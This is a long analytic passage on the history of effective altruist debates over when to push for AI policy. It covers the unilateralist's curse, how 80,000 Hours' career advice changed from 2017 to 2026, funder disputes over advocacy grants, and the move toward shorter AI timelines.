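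The formula values a lost opportunity at zero, which is too high if it was lost because someone else passed a worse law. With the original numbers, waiting is no better than acting now if that law is worth −70. Path dependence is then a reason to act early, since other people's choices can last as long as one's own. Karnofsky's interest in funding research that might hold off premature regulation was one response to this problem.

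The argument for waiting is stronger if nobody else is likely to move first. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observed that governments seldom regulate new technologies in advance and rarely do it well when they try, which suggests that the policy gap might remain for a while. But Armstrong also warned that a large technology company could move first by releasing a product so popular that governments would be unlikely to regulate it away, even if it harmed a large class of people. In that case, a lack of early policy would itself be hard to reverse.

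### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far has concerned one group's decision, but several groups could each have gone public with a proposal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this calls for more caution. If many well-meaning actors can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, so such steps happen more often than they should.

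They imagine that each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one judges the benefits to be larger and goes ahead. That country needn't be selfish or more biased than the others. All twenty may be estimating the project's value honestly, with random errors, but the highest estimate determines what happens, and the highest estimate is usually too high.

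If N actors independently judge a harmful step, and each has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten groups with a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a single group.

The figure depends on the groups' errors being independent, which is doubtful in a small community whose members read the same authors and apply to the same funders. If all ten groups always made the same judgement, the risk would fall back to 10%, but their agreement would also be less reassuring. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* made this point, saying that a majority who all take their opinion from one guru provide little evidence beyond the guru's own view.

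Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people acting for the common good should make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can begin by sharing their information and reasoning, although this takes time, may not produce agreement, and can do harm if the information itself is dangerous.

They can also correct their own estimates by asking what the step would be worth if theirs were the most optimistic in the group. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but if there are four actors, each should hold back unless their estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the errors. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision.

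The remaining remedy is to let the group decide while continuing to think for oneself, or "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. Where a vote is impractical, each member can try to imagine how it would go. In the example with ten groups, a majority would approve the harmful step only if at least six were wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.015% if their errors are independent. The paper's historical example is the American microbiologists who in 1974 agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines.

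The "wide consensus" that Flynn reported could work in much the same way. Someone who privately thought strict liability was a good idea had a reason to keep quiet, because most of her peers thought it was too early to say.

However, deferring to the group can also block every action. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of misjudging a good step as harmful, and a single objection is enough to stop it, the chance that nobody takes it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this problem with vetoes in the UN Security Council, and their principle covers people who spoil a project as well as people who start one. Under a majority vote, no single group could start or block a project alone. But an informal community rarely votes, and its members may hold back whenever respected colleagues object. AI strategy is so disputed that anyone who waited for a consensus might never act.

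Another objection is that defying one's peers seems to have turned out well in the past. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess boldness did good.

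*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this reply as a reason to reject the principle. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the loss of funding still discourage dissent, so a further rule favouring conformity would only slow progress. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, likewise suggests that people may already conform about as much as they should. The worry about adding to the pressure to conform seems fair in a field with so few grantmakers.

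It is also unclear how well the curse fits AI policy, because no advocacy group can pass a law alone. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly hand it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. A legislature may likewise catch the dangers in a bad bill, if it understands the subject well enough. But a single group can attract alarming press coverage or give the whole community a partisan reputation, and no later review would undo that.

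Armstrong thought the curse mattered most where society lacks such safeguards: small risks of enormous harm, badly regulated areas and new technologies. He believed future AI would combine all three. But he was thinking mainly of companies that release a technology to millions of people, so his argument supports caution by AI developers more than caution by people who want to regulate them.

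## What 80,000 Hours told people who wanted to work on AI policy

Flynn and Muehlhauser wanted people to spend years preparing for decisions that might come suddenly. 80,000 Hours told readers what to study, where to apply and what to avoid as they prepared. It has been revising this advice since 2017, and its edits reflect some of the change of mind about advocacy.

### Research before advocacy

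Miles Brundage wrote the first guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, in 2017, soon after he joined the Future of Humanity Institute. He described four main roles: research, jobs in government or industry, advocacy, and recruiting other people. He thought research was probably worth more than advocacy at the time, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote", but he wrote that advocacy "may eventually be critical" if the best solution needed many different groups to take part.

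He thought putting long-term policies into practice could wait too. He expected it to be years before this work mattered as much as research, so people without obvious credentials might do best to spend that time gaining knowledge and experience.

Brundage thought the research could not wait, because solutions might take a long time to put into effect and nobody could rule out a sudden advance in AI. He also thought some questions were easier to settle while AI was less advanced and fewer people had fixed views or interests. He wanted research to start early partly because of a danger similar to the one Flynn gave as a reason to delay action, which was that options would be closed off.

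His very broad open questions included whether AI would help hackers more than defenders, and whether developers could agree in advance on what counts as a risky deployment. On autonomous weapons, he asked which signs of progress would show that it was time to regulate cheap weapons that private citizens could use, and whether limiting these weapons was desirable at all, since that might push development underground. Karnofsky had expressed the same worry about regulating AI in general. But Brundage also suggested the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as a place to work on near-term policy, so he wasn't telling everyone to avoid campaigns.

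In an appendix, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy listed the questions he most wanted answered. One was how companies, governments and researchers could realistically respond to each of the most plausible scenarios for transformative AI. Another was which milestones would show that such AI was getting closer, and how likely each was within 5, 10 and 15 years. Beckstead thought the field was so undeveloped that a self-directed person might make progress alone, and that 50 to 500 hours was a reasonable trial.

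In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours released on 6 June 2017, Wiblin (2017) asked Brundage whether governments should be introducing regulations or at least preparing them. Brundage wanted governments to employ people who understood AI. But on the longer-term issues, he doubted that anyone should "rush into a situation where governments are leading this", because they might treat AI as a matter of national security and make an arms race worse.

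He did sketch one possible mechanism, in which developers would get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring and followed certain practices. He stressed that he hadn't worked the idea out fully, and said of the field that "we don't yet have anything super actionable". He compared AI policy to technical safety research a few years earlier, when researchers had identified the problem but didn't yet have a research agenda. He hoped that policy researchers would produce specific proposals over the next few years.

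Wiblin also asked whether newcomers might do harm by encouraging bad regulation, intensifying a race or discrediting the subject. Brundage thought this was a reasonable concern, but he pointed out that journalists would use pictures of the Terminator anyway and that there were also "risks of not acting". He suggested that people talk to others in the field, look at surveys of experts and build confidence gradually. Flynn gave a stronger warning later that year.

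### The odds of a career in Washington

80,000 Hours next made a detailed case for working in or around the US government. Niel Bowerman, its specialist on AI policy careers, wrote the article, which first appeared in January 2019 according to 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive*. Its original title began "The case for building expertise", which suited a community that did not yet know what to ask for. The announcement, 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, lists among its sources three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers.

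Bowerman argued that a career in government offered a small chance of a very large effect. To give a sense of scale, he divided the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress decides each year, by the number of people at different levels of seniority. The results appear in the July 2023 revision of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019). The revised text still gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, but the results fit the $1.7 trillion that a footnote gives for 2022. The last column below repeats the division with $1.2 trillion.

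| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person, as published | Budget per person at $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

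Bowerman called this a very rough heuristic. The same dollars appear in every row, and junior staff control far less money than the average. Budgets may also be a poor measure of influence over AI, since an agreement between governments to avoid a race could matter enormously and cost very little.

He then estimated the chance of reaching the Senior Executive Service, the layer of managers just below the political appointees. According to a model he described as very simplistic, a federal employee in Washington could expect to spend 6% of a career there, and he guessed that the average 80,000 Hours reader had a better than 6% chance of getting in at all. The 6% looks high, because the headcounts in the table give about 3% even counting every political appointee.

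The call for "hundreds of people" came from another calculation. Bowerman thought it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people who understood the issues around advanced AI. If about one entrant in ten reaches a senior role, perhaps 200 people should start.

These numbers measure influence, not how much a career would reduce the risk from AI. An official who controls $100 million can do harm with it as well as good. Bowerman acknowledged that it could be hard to predict whether a given action was on balance positive or negative, and that it might be unclear how to use any influence one gained, except perhaps to stop obviously bad things from happening. Federal employees had told him that they did good more often by preventing harmful policies than by creating remarkable ones. If that's right, someone in government could be useful without favouring any particular AI law.

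Bowerman thought a person working on AI policy would need several conditions to hold to have an unusually large effect. The person would have to be in the right office at the right time and know what to do there. There would also have to be critical junctures, meaning moments when a choice sets the later path of AI development, and international coordination would need to be difficult but not impossible. He thought it unlikely that all these conditions would hold together, so the median outcome was little social impact. He still recommended the career for its expected value. He generally thought a policy job at a leading AI company was the better place to start for people who could get one.

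The 2023 revision made small changes to the summary. It changed "a chance" that the career would have little impact, the wording used in 2019, to "a significant chance". It also dropped "one day" from the description of roles that "may one day allow" people to work on the most relevant areas of AI policy, and named a potential licensing regime and a programme of standards and evaluations among those areas.

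### From learning to pushing

Around December 2021, 80,000 Hours was still telling newcomers to spend their first few years learning about the issues, meeting people and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It warned that people could easily make things worse by accident, and referred them to the unilateralist's curse. It also repeated Flynn's 2017 view that the field needed disentanglement research. It thought policy jobs could absorb hundreds of people, which is compatible with its caution about advocacy because someone can take a job in a Senate office and learn how laws get made without lobbying for a particular law.

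By mid-2023, 80,000 Hours was noticeably more open to action. In a new review of AI governance careers, it wrote that public attention after the release of ChatGPT was "potentially opening up opportunities for policy that could mitigate the threats". It thought parts of the community "may be coalescing around some ideas", and cited Muehlhauser's list of possible policies and a survey of expert opinion. But it added that "there's no roadmap here", and that the best ideas might still be missing.

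The lack of good proposals had been a reason to put off advocacy in 2017, but by 2023 it was a reason to write some quickly. 80,000 Hours said the world needed more concrete policies that would tackle the biggest threats, since few were ready for governments to adopt. It was less confident about research in general, because several experts had warned that much AI governance research might prove useless.

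The 2023 review treated "advocacy and lobbying" as one of six kinds of work likely to be important. It discussed campaigns to slow or halt the development of more powerful models, which 80,000 Hours thought might be the best approach. People with strong ties to AI companies could find it hard to reach that conclusion or argue for it, so it might be better to work for an independent group. But 80,000 Hours knew of few advocacy jobs, because there was not yet a large public movement to reduce the risks from AI. It suggested that people test their aptitude and build relevant experience before jobs opened up.

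In a post about AI policy careers, Brundage (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, called the advice in his old guide "basically obsolete" because the field changed so fast. OpenAI had not existed when he started out, and many non-profits were only a few months old. He didn't retract his earlier view of advocacy, but he wrote that policy work can come too early, when it is too abstract to help anyone make a decision, or too late, when the opportunity has passed. He also had the impression that there were too many applicants for junior research jobs and too few senior researchers to supervise them, which complicates the case for recruiting hundreds more beginners.

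In November 2025, after shifting towards AI earlier that year, 80,000 Hours published a guide to the most influential places to work. *The US AI policy landscape* told readers worried about geopolitical competition that they "might push for international agreements" on shared safety standards. Readers who feared that AI systems could take over might try to require safety evaluations before companies deployed powerful systems. The guide presented these as examples, not as a list of the best policies. But four years earlier, 80,000 Hours had used the verb "push" for something that newcomers should not do.

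The 2025 guide still recommended general preparation. A congressional intern might spend much of the day answering phones, but would learn how policy works and meet useful people. The advice on how long to prepare had changed. 80,000 Hours reported that many people thought the best time to act was before AI systems became very powerful, which might be soon. The guide said that people who expected the main decisions within three to five years should probably focus on AI earlier and choose a short master's degree over a law degree or doctorate. Bowerman's article, even as revised in 2023, had recommended law degrees from Yale or Harvard.

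The guide also listed advocacy organizations among the places to work, and an article about them followed. *Advocacy to shape the trajectory of AI* (Beard, 2026) described work ranging from lobbying decision-makers to mobilizing grassroots movements, and credited advocates with driving "real change". But 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* rates the career only "Sometimes recommended", for people whose personal fit is especially good. It advises against the career for anyone who would dislike tailoring a message to an audience with different views, or would be unhappy with incremental progress.

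### Which warnings survived

80,000 Hours became more willing to recommend political work but continued to warn that such work could do harm. The table compares its warnings from 2017 and 2023 with those on its current page about federal jobs, *AI policy in the US government* (2026).

| Possible harm | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging an arms race or raising geopolitical tensions | Yes | Yes | No |
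| Discrediting the field through poor or misleading claims | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promoting one policy at the expense of a better one | No | Yes | No |
| Setting a precedent that dangerous actors could exploit | No | Yes | No |
| Suggesting that the risks are under control when they aren't | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressing very beneficial technology | No | Yes | Yes |
| Polarizing opinion or tying AI safety to one political camp | No | Yes | Yes |
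| Making mistakes that are hard to reverse | No | Yes | Yes |

80,000 Hours may still believe the warnings missing from its 2026 page, which covers only government jobs. The 2023 review also covered companies, research and international work. The additions made in 2023 are more informative. Once 80,000 Hours accepted that readers might soon influence real laws, it started to describe how a law can go wrong.

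The 2023 review also told would-be advocates to consult others first, particularly people they respected who might disagree with them about tactics. This advice is close to the remedy Bostrom and colleagues proposed for the unilateralist's curse, though it asks people to listen to their peers without necessarily deferring to them.

The worry about lock-in became more explicit over time. In its general guidance of 2023, 80,000 Hours advised people to "avoid hard-to-reverse actions". In 2026 it wrote that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report, and it listed among the drawbacks of federal jobs a higher risk of accidental harm than in most other governance careers. It now uses this as a reason to get good people into government, as well as a reason for them to be careful.

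80,000 Hours worries that AI regulation could aim at a threat that has since changed, and gives American opioid laws as an example. Congress passed major legislation in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths continued to rise through 2022, driven by illegally produced fentanyl. The example is a good argument for laws that officials can update, but a weaker one for waiting, since a later law could also have missed the next drug.

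80,000 Hours also changed its mind about which obstacle mattered most. In 2017 Brundage thought there were too few good proposals, and the 2023 review largely agreed. By 2026, however, 80,000 Hours considered implementation "often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas". Implementation includes drafting language that holds up and negotiating between agencies, which people learn mostly by doing them.

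80,000 Hours seems to have grown more cautious about the Department of Defense. In November 2025 it named the department among the especially promising places to work. On the 2026 page, it warns of "significant potential for harm" there and says it hasn't recommended many of the department's jobs. In a separate review of roles that involve working alongside the military, it warns that staff might lend legitimacy to dangerous deployments of AI.

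### Whether the advice led or followed

80,000 Hours mostly followed others on advocacy. Its more favourable 2023 account came after ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause, and explicitly cited the new public attention as a reason policy opportunities might be opening. It looked to Muehlhauser and surveyed experts for signs of agreement. The separate article on advocacy appeared in May 2026, more than three years after the letter. Some delay is natural for a careers service, because it has little to recommend until organisations are hiring.

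When 80,000 Hours recommended research before advocacy, it was largely passing on the opinion of people who already held that view, so its guides were not an independent check on the consensus either. Brundage thanked Flynn, Dafoe, Toner and Beckstead for comments on earlier versions of his guide. Bowerman's article thanks Flynn, Dafoe and Toner for conversations and comments, along with Muehlhauser, who worked for 80,000 Hours' main funder. This doesn't mean that they dictated the advice, and both articles say that the people thanked don't necessarily agree with it.

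80,000 Hours has a better claim to have been early in telling people to prepare. It was encouraging them to work in government four years before ChatGPT made AI policy fashionable, and someone who took Bowerman's advice in January 2019 could have had a degree and some experience in Washington by early 2023. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* uses CSET as its example of how such work can pay off. In 2019, when most policymakers weren't thinking about AI, the think tank's researchers began to study export controls on AI hardware, and they later testified to Congress on how useful those controls might be. This is one success, chosen by an organization that had recommended the path. It also required both patience and a specific policy to discuss by the time Congress was interested.

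## Those who argued for acting sooner, 2017 to 2022

Flynn reported a wide consensus against acting early, but several people who replied to him in 2017 doubted that the consensus was right. In 2022, Sam Hilton, who had worked on policy in Britain, made a similar case against one of the community's main funders, and the funder responded publicly.

### Replies to Flynn's post

The fullest objection came from klevanoff, a pseudonymous commenter who claimed an inside view of policymaking, in *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*. klevanoff accepted that bad early policies can be hard to correct and that people should ideally act only when they are nearly certain, but argued that AI strategy was full of "wicked problems", so complex that people may never settle them. Confidence in most recommendations would therefore stay fairly low, and further research might not be worthwhile.

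klevanoff also used path dependence, Flynn's own reason for waiting, as a reason to act, since most of the people who would otherwise set early policy cared less about rigour and human welfare. Influence may be path-dependent too. People who gain standing with officials early tend to have more of it later, even if the laws themselves are easy to change. A community that refused to recommend anything would leave that standing to others.

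The earlier worked example leaves out this disadvantage of waiting. It assumes that a group will be as influential after waiting as it is now, which makes waiting worth 24 and acting now worth 10. If waiting also halved the group's chance of getting its policy adopted, waiting would be worth only 12.

klevanoff saw three advantages in starting early:

- People tend to judge a subject by the first account they hear of it, so it would help if officials first met AI as a safety problem and not as a source of military advantage.
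- A published proposal attracts critics and supporters who can improve it, and there is usually time for this because research seldom becomes policy overnight.
- If some mistakes are unavoidable, it is better to make them while they are cheap.

The last point works only if the mistakes are reversible, which Flynn doubted. klevanoff admitted that people might not know in advance which actions they could undo, and suggested research on path dependence in policymaking. Freitas-Groff's study of referendums is research of this kind, but it came six years later.

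klevanoff predicted that AI would not remain neglected for long. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had started an AI programme. Officials who had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks about the strategic importance of AI. The prediction was right but somewhat early, if 80,000 Hours is correct that most policymakers still weren't thinking about AI in 2019. Advocates who had rushed out proposals in 2017 might have found few listeners, though they would also have had few rivals.

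klevanoff stopped short of calling for immediate action, and instead asked the community to decide how much uncertainty it was willing to accept. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, later made a related argument about governments, that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead them to neglect some risks systematically.

A second commenter doubted that the research Flynn was waiting for would ever make policy goals clear enough. According to *AI policy is important, but we don’t really know where to begin* (2017), the time for effective action in some areas might be as short as one to five years. The commenter thought it might be better to "start iterating and create feedback loops" than to wait. The commenter thought foreseeing everything that could go wrong with a policy was a bit like foreseeing every flaw in an AI system's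 design, except that people were more likely to get a chance to correct the policy. Even then, correcting it could prove very hard or impossible.

This commenter proposed starting on only one new policy, a set of programmes to connect researchers in different countries. That is about as safe as Flynn's own short list of recommendations, so the two differed less in what they proposed doing than in their general principles.

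In another reply, someone with experience of the medical establishment questioned whether this kind of research could work at all. They thought that ten clever effective altruists theorizing about that establishment would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, they suggested, people might learn more by dealing with those institutions, or by working inside them on less important issues. On this view, people were needed in government to find things out, whereas Flynn wanted them there mainly to act on the research once it was finished.

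A commenter called WillPearson, replying to klevanoff, suggested that people worried about general AI start by working on job losses from narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Politicians were preparing for those losses but thought general AI was too far off to plan for. People worried about general AI could make clear that this work was only the beginning, and build a reputation that would help them later.

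Some replies dissented, but one reader agreed that the community wasn't ready for large-scale policy work, while warning that complete certainty might never come. Flynn answered a few questions under *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, but no reply from him to klevanoff appears there.

### Hilton's complaint and the parliamentary group

In August 2022, Hilton published *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*. The fund said it wanted to support policy analysis and advocacy, but as far as he could tell, it almost never paid for new projects that tried to influence policy. He told people with such projects to apply to other funders instead, such as the Future of Life Institute.

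The fund had supported Hilton himself in 2019. Its only public grant for policy advocacy had gone to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in the United Kingdom, one of the earliest longtermist advocacy projects. All-party groups are informal bodies in which members of Parliament from different parties work on a subject together. They can question ministers, hold meetings and publicize proposals, but they can't make law.

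Hilton claimed that the group had brought about a policy change for every nine months of work, or every £35,000 spent, which is about the size of the fund's average grant. A commenter who admitted to being biased thought it had improved British policy, particularly on risk management, and linked to independent reviews and to criticism. The number of policy changes is a weak measure of success, because a small procedural change counts the same as a major one and the total doesn't show what would have happened without the group. But if the claim is even roughly right, a small team was able to influence government cheaply before the public paid much attention to AI.

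Hilton knew of five groups the fund had turned down: one from an established think tank, three that wanted to start something like a think tank, and one that planned mass campaigning. All of them looked competent to him. One had since received money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a major donor to effective altruism. Staff at two leading organizations had also told Hilton that effective altruist funders were reluctant to support new policy work.

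The reasons applicants reported were often unhelpful. Some heard that their project carried serious risks that the fund couldn't specify, or that an unnamed person had vetoed it. Others heard that new policy projects were too risky, or that a successful one would be hard to shut down if the fund later changed its mind.

Hilton called his evidence circumstantial and acknowledged that the rejected projects might have been harmful. His count of grants was also too low, because he relied largely on public reports. A participant who spoke for the fund explained that nearly all policy applicants asked it not to publish anything about them, and that it often referred them to private donors. But the fund's staff had told Hilton that they set a higher bar for policy work, and the head of the fund soon confirmed this.

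### Bergal's reply

The fund regularly paid for policy research, including work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but set a much higher bar for projects that dealt directly with policymakers. Asya Bergal, who led the fund, could think of only three such grants in the previous year, two of them to new projects. She defended the higher bar but spoke only for herself, since each fund manager made their own judgements.

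She confirmed several of Hilton's other suspicions in a milder form. She preferred applicants with more policy experience, though not necessarily the 20 years Hilton had heard. The fund was more cautious about organizations than about other projects, because an organization may survive after its funder has lost faith in it. The fund had also turned down some projects after receiving information about the people involved, and had kept its sources private.

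On borderline policy grants, Bergal relied heavily on other people who worked in policy. She thought they had a stake in the decision because a badly run project could damage their own projects. But these advisers disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so her decisions depended a lot on whom she asked.

Hilton feared that advisers with very different views might together veto almost everything. If each would independently object to 30% of good projects, two advisers would block 51% of them and five would block 83%. The fund replied that it rarely asked more than one or two advisers, though it admitted that it probably wouldn't support a policy project if its adviser was negative about it. It might also have been asking more advisers about policy than about other subjects.

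Bergal named four ways contact with policymakers could do harm. Many of the projects the fund had rejected were about AI, and another reason she gave for rejecting these was that she did not think the community had "very good concrete asks" for policymakers on the subject.

Muehlhauser wrote that he broadly disagreed with Hilton and agreed with Bergal, but didn't say on which points. Hilton answered that he broadly agreed with Bergal too, since both had said that the fund set a higher bar for policy work. He had wanted to discuss whether this was wise.

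Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, was more sceptical than Bergal. He had interviewed Hilton for an earlier application, and Hilton remembered an hour of questions about whether policy work was a waste of time. Habryka called this account a strawman. He had asked how the project would overcome the obstacles that many people in policy report, and he put similar questions to people who wanted to do technical research on AI alignment. But he did expect some alignment research to succeed, and he thought additional bad policy advocacy would do more harm than additional bad research.

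Habryka was especially doubtful about attempts to get clever people into government. He had seen several fail, and many people had told him it was hard to think clearly inside government institutions. He also thought seeking power in this way was somewhat uncooperative. These objections apply to the patient career-building that Flynn and 80,000 Hours had recommended, so he was hardly defending the earlier consensus. Bergal said that Habryka had been the main evaluator for almost none of the fund's policy applications and that his style of questioning was unusual.

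### The four risks

A commenter apparently called Ian agreed with Hilton. He said he knew how at least three effective altruist grantmakers worked, and that they tended to overrate the danger of accidental harm. The table lists his answers to Bergal's four risks, along with her response.

| Risk | Ian's answer | Bergal's response |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing harmful policies | Lobbyists, officials, journalists and think tanks all contest new policies, so bad ones rarely pass. | Very unlikely for most grants |
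| Making an issue partisan | Election campaigns are much more likely to do this than ordinary policy work. | Very unlikely for most grants |
| Making longtermists look incompetent or unpleasant to work with | An unimpressive advocate won't get far, and longtermism has credible allies. | People can take up an official's time and leave a bad impression without getting anything passed. |
| Taking up the space that better projects need | Policymakers already hear from many groups, and one more won't crowd out the rest. | Other longtermists may think someone already has the job, or feel obliged to work with the existing project. |

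Ian's first answer resembles Armstrong's point that later trials can catch the malaria researcher's mistakes. Ian's answer depends on the later checks being good. Industry lobbyists will notice if an AI bill costs their employers money, but they have less reason to notice if it makes a catastrophe more likely 20 years later. Ian also limited his argument to Western democracies.

Bergal seems to have the better argument on the third risk. Officials remember the people they meet, and a failed meeting can still affect how they receive the next group. Her worry that one project could discourage others from starting similar ones is plausible in a small community where people avoid competing with friends, and she had seen this happen in other effective altruist projects.

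Her concession on the first two risks is more important. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 about bringing on harmful regulation, but by 2022 the head of a major longtermist fund considered it very unlikely that most policy grants would lead to harmful policies. But she added that these risks rise when a project is unusually good at getting things done. Her reassurance therefore applies least to the projects chosen by a funder that looks for advocates who can change the law.

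Ian complained that grantmakers rarely spelled out how a project might do harm, how likely the harm was and how it compared with the benefits. He said they also hardly ever considered what would happen if they did nothing, and whom the policymaker would listen to instead. Bergal replied that the fund had too little time to quantify the risks of every application. She said she had rejected projects mainly because their policy requests didn't seem very good, and also because of problems with the particular people or plans. Ian accepted that it made sense to judge projects mainly by their potential benefits, but he still thought a funder without a proper risk analysis shouldn't fall back on extreme precaution.

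### Flynn runs for Congress

Ian used the May 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon to examine whether the fear of partisanship was justified. Flynn, who had advised people in 2017 not to propose policies too early, ran in that primary. His decision to run may not have been a change of mind, since his 2017 post had recommended party politics as a way to prepare.

A political action committee funded by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn, over 200 times the fund's average grant. Flynn still came a distant second to Andrea Salinas, who went on to win the seat.

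Ian described the campaign as one of the riskiest things effective altruists had attempted. A Democrat had campaigned on their ideas with support from two of the party's largest donors, yet longtermism had hardly become political. Ian's working hypothesis was that trying to do good and help people is not very polarizing.

The campaign is weak evidence for this. Flynn's primary opponents were all Democrats and, as Ian acknowledged, Republicans had no need to attack a candidate who never reached the general election. Ian was also writing within months of the vote, when there had been little time for a reaction to develop. And because Flynn campaigned largely on preventing pandemics, the result is a poor guide to how the parties would divide over AI regulation, which would impose costs on particular companies. Still, the campaign suggests that one expensive defeat needn't give a whole movement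 a partisan reputation.

### Whether each side answered the other

The advocates answered the funders' fear of harm fairly well, but argued less convincingly that their AI proposals would do much good. The funders never directly addressed what might be lost by turning projects away. About a month after the main exchange, Hilton wrote that he and Bergal had "just talked past each other". He had asked how funders managed risk, and she had replied that the projects had little upside.

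Hilton then argued that there was no shortage of proposals. He cited *Future Proof*, the 2021 report on British resilience, and a database of more than 250 policies on existential risk. As examples for AI, he proposed that governments be cautious about military uses and have incentives to hire competent staff who understand risk. In two years of policy work, he had never run out of AI proposals with little downside.

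This shows that advocates had things to ask for, but Bergal doubted whether the requests were any good. Hilton then conceded much of her point, at least for Britain. He thought AI policy there had a minimal chance of reducing existential risk because the subject was outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed.

Hilton had already argued with Muehlhauser about the lack of agreed goals in 2021. He thought hardly anyone had tried to set intermediate goals with the methods governments use for long-term planning, such as mapping possible futures and testing options against them. He had found it fairly easy to identify useful aims himself, such as making sure people with influence over AI were equipped to make good decisions. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of unpublished work of this kind, but it usually failed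 to persuade anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Some of his colleagues in the field objected even to making governments better informed about AI, in some cases because they thought it wouldn't matter much rather than because they expected harm.

In 2022 the two sides disagreed partly because they had different applicants in mind. Bergal said that many of the rejected projects were about AI, whereas none of the applications Hilton knew of focused on it. Hilton guessed that AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as pandemics and unknown dangers were, but that policy work in Britain could address the other dangers about six times as easily. On those numbers, a pound spent on policy for the other dangers would do twice as much good as a pound spent on AI policy. He didn't explain how he arrived at them, but even a much smaller difference would mean that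 a lack of good AI proposals was no reason to turn down a group working on pandemics.

Hilton's strongest argument was that refusing to fund a project can do harm. He pointed out that money can make a project safer, for instance by paying for a competent press officer. Refusing it can mean missing an opportunity such as the one COVID-19 created, when governments suddenly wanted advice on pandemics. It can also lead a community to value people who think over people who act.

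Bergal's view of the upside partly answers this, since little is lost by rejecting a project that would have achieved little. But she was judging the requests that advocates could make in 2022. An advocacy group might have been worth funding for the contacts and experience it would have by the time better requests or more willing listeners came along. klevanoff had made much the same argument about early influence five years earlier. Bergal did not reply further in the thread.

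## How shorter AI timelines changed the value of waiting

The argument for waiting assumes that the chance to act will last, which is less likely the sooner transformative AI arrives. Between 2016 and 2022, some influential longtermists came to expect it years earlier. This change alone would have reduced the value of waiting only moderately, and its timing doesn't match that of the turn to advocacy very well, though it is an obvious explanation for the turn.

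### From a rough guess to a model

In 2016, Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support his estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036, but highly confident only that it would support at least 1%. He relied mostly on detailed conversations with a few technical advisers. The three he spoke to most, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were friends and fairly junior researchers. Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky gave less weight to surveys. In the one he found most useful, AI researchers estimated the year by which there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that many had answered without much thought.

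By 2020 there was more evidence about AI timelines. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a task such as translation from a few examples, and published several papers on scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Scaling laws let developers estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before they pay to train it, but not which new tasks it will be able to do.

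Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used scaling laws in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Her test for transformative AI was more specific than Karnofsky's. As she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), it had to make economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy would double in two and a half years instead of 25. Her method, known as "biological anchors", worked roughly like this:

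1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs, and assume that the AI model must be of a similar size.
2. Use scaling laws to work out how much data, and therefore how much computation, it would take to train that model.
3. Lower this requirement each year as training methods improve.
4. Project how much computation the largest AI project could buy as prices fall and budgets grow.
5. Find the year in which the project could afford the training.

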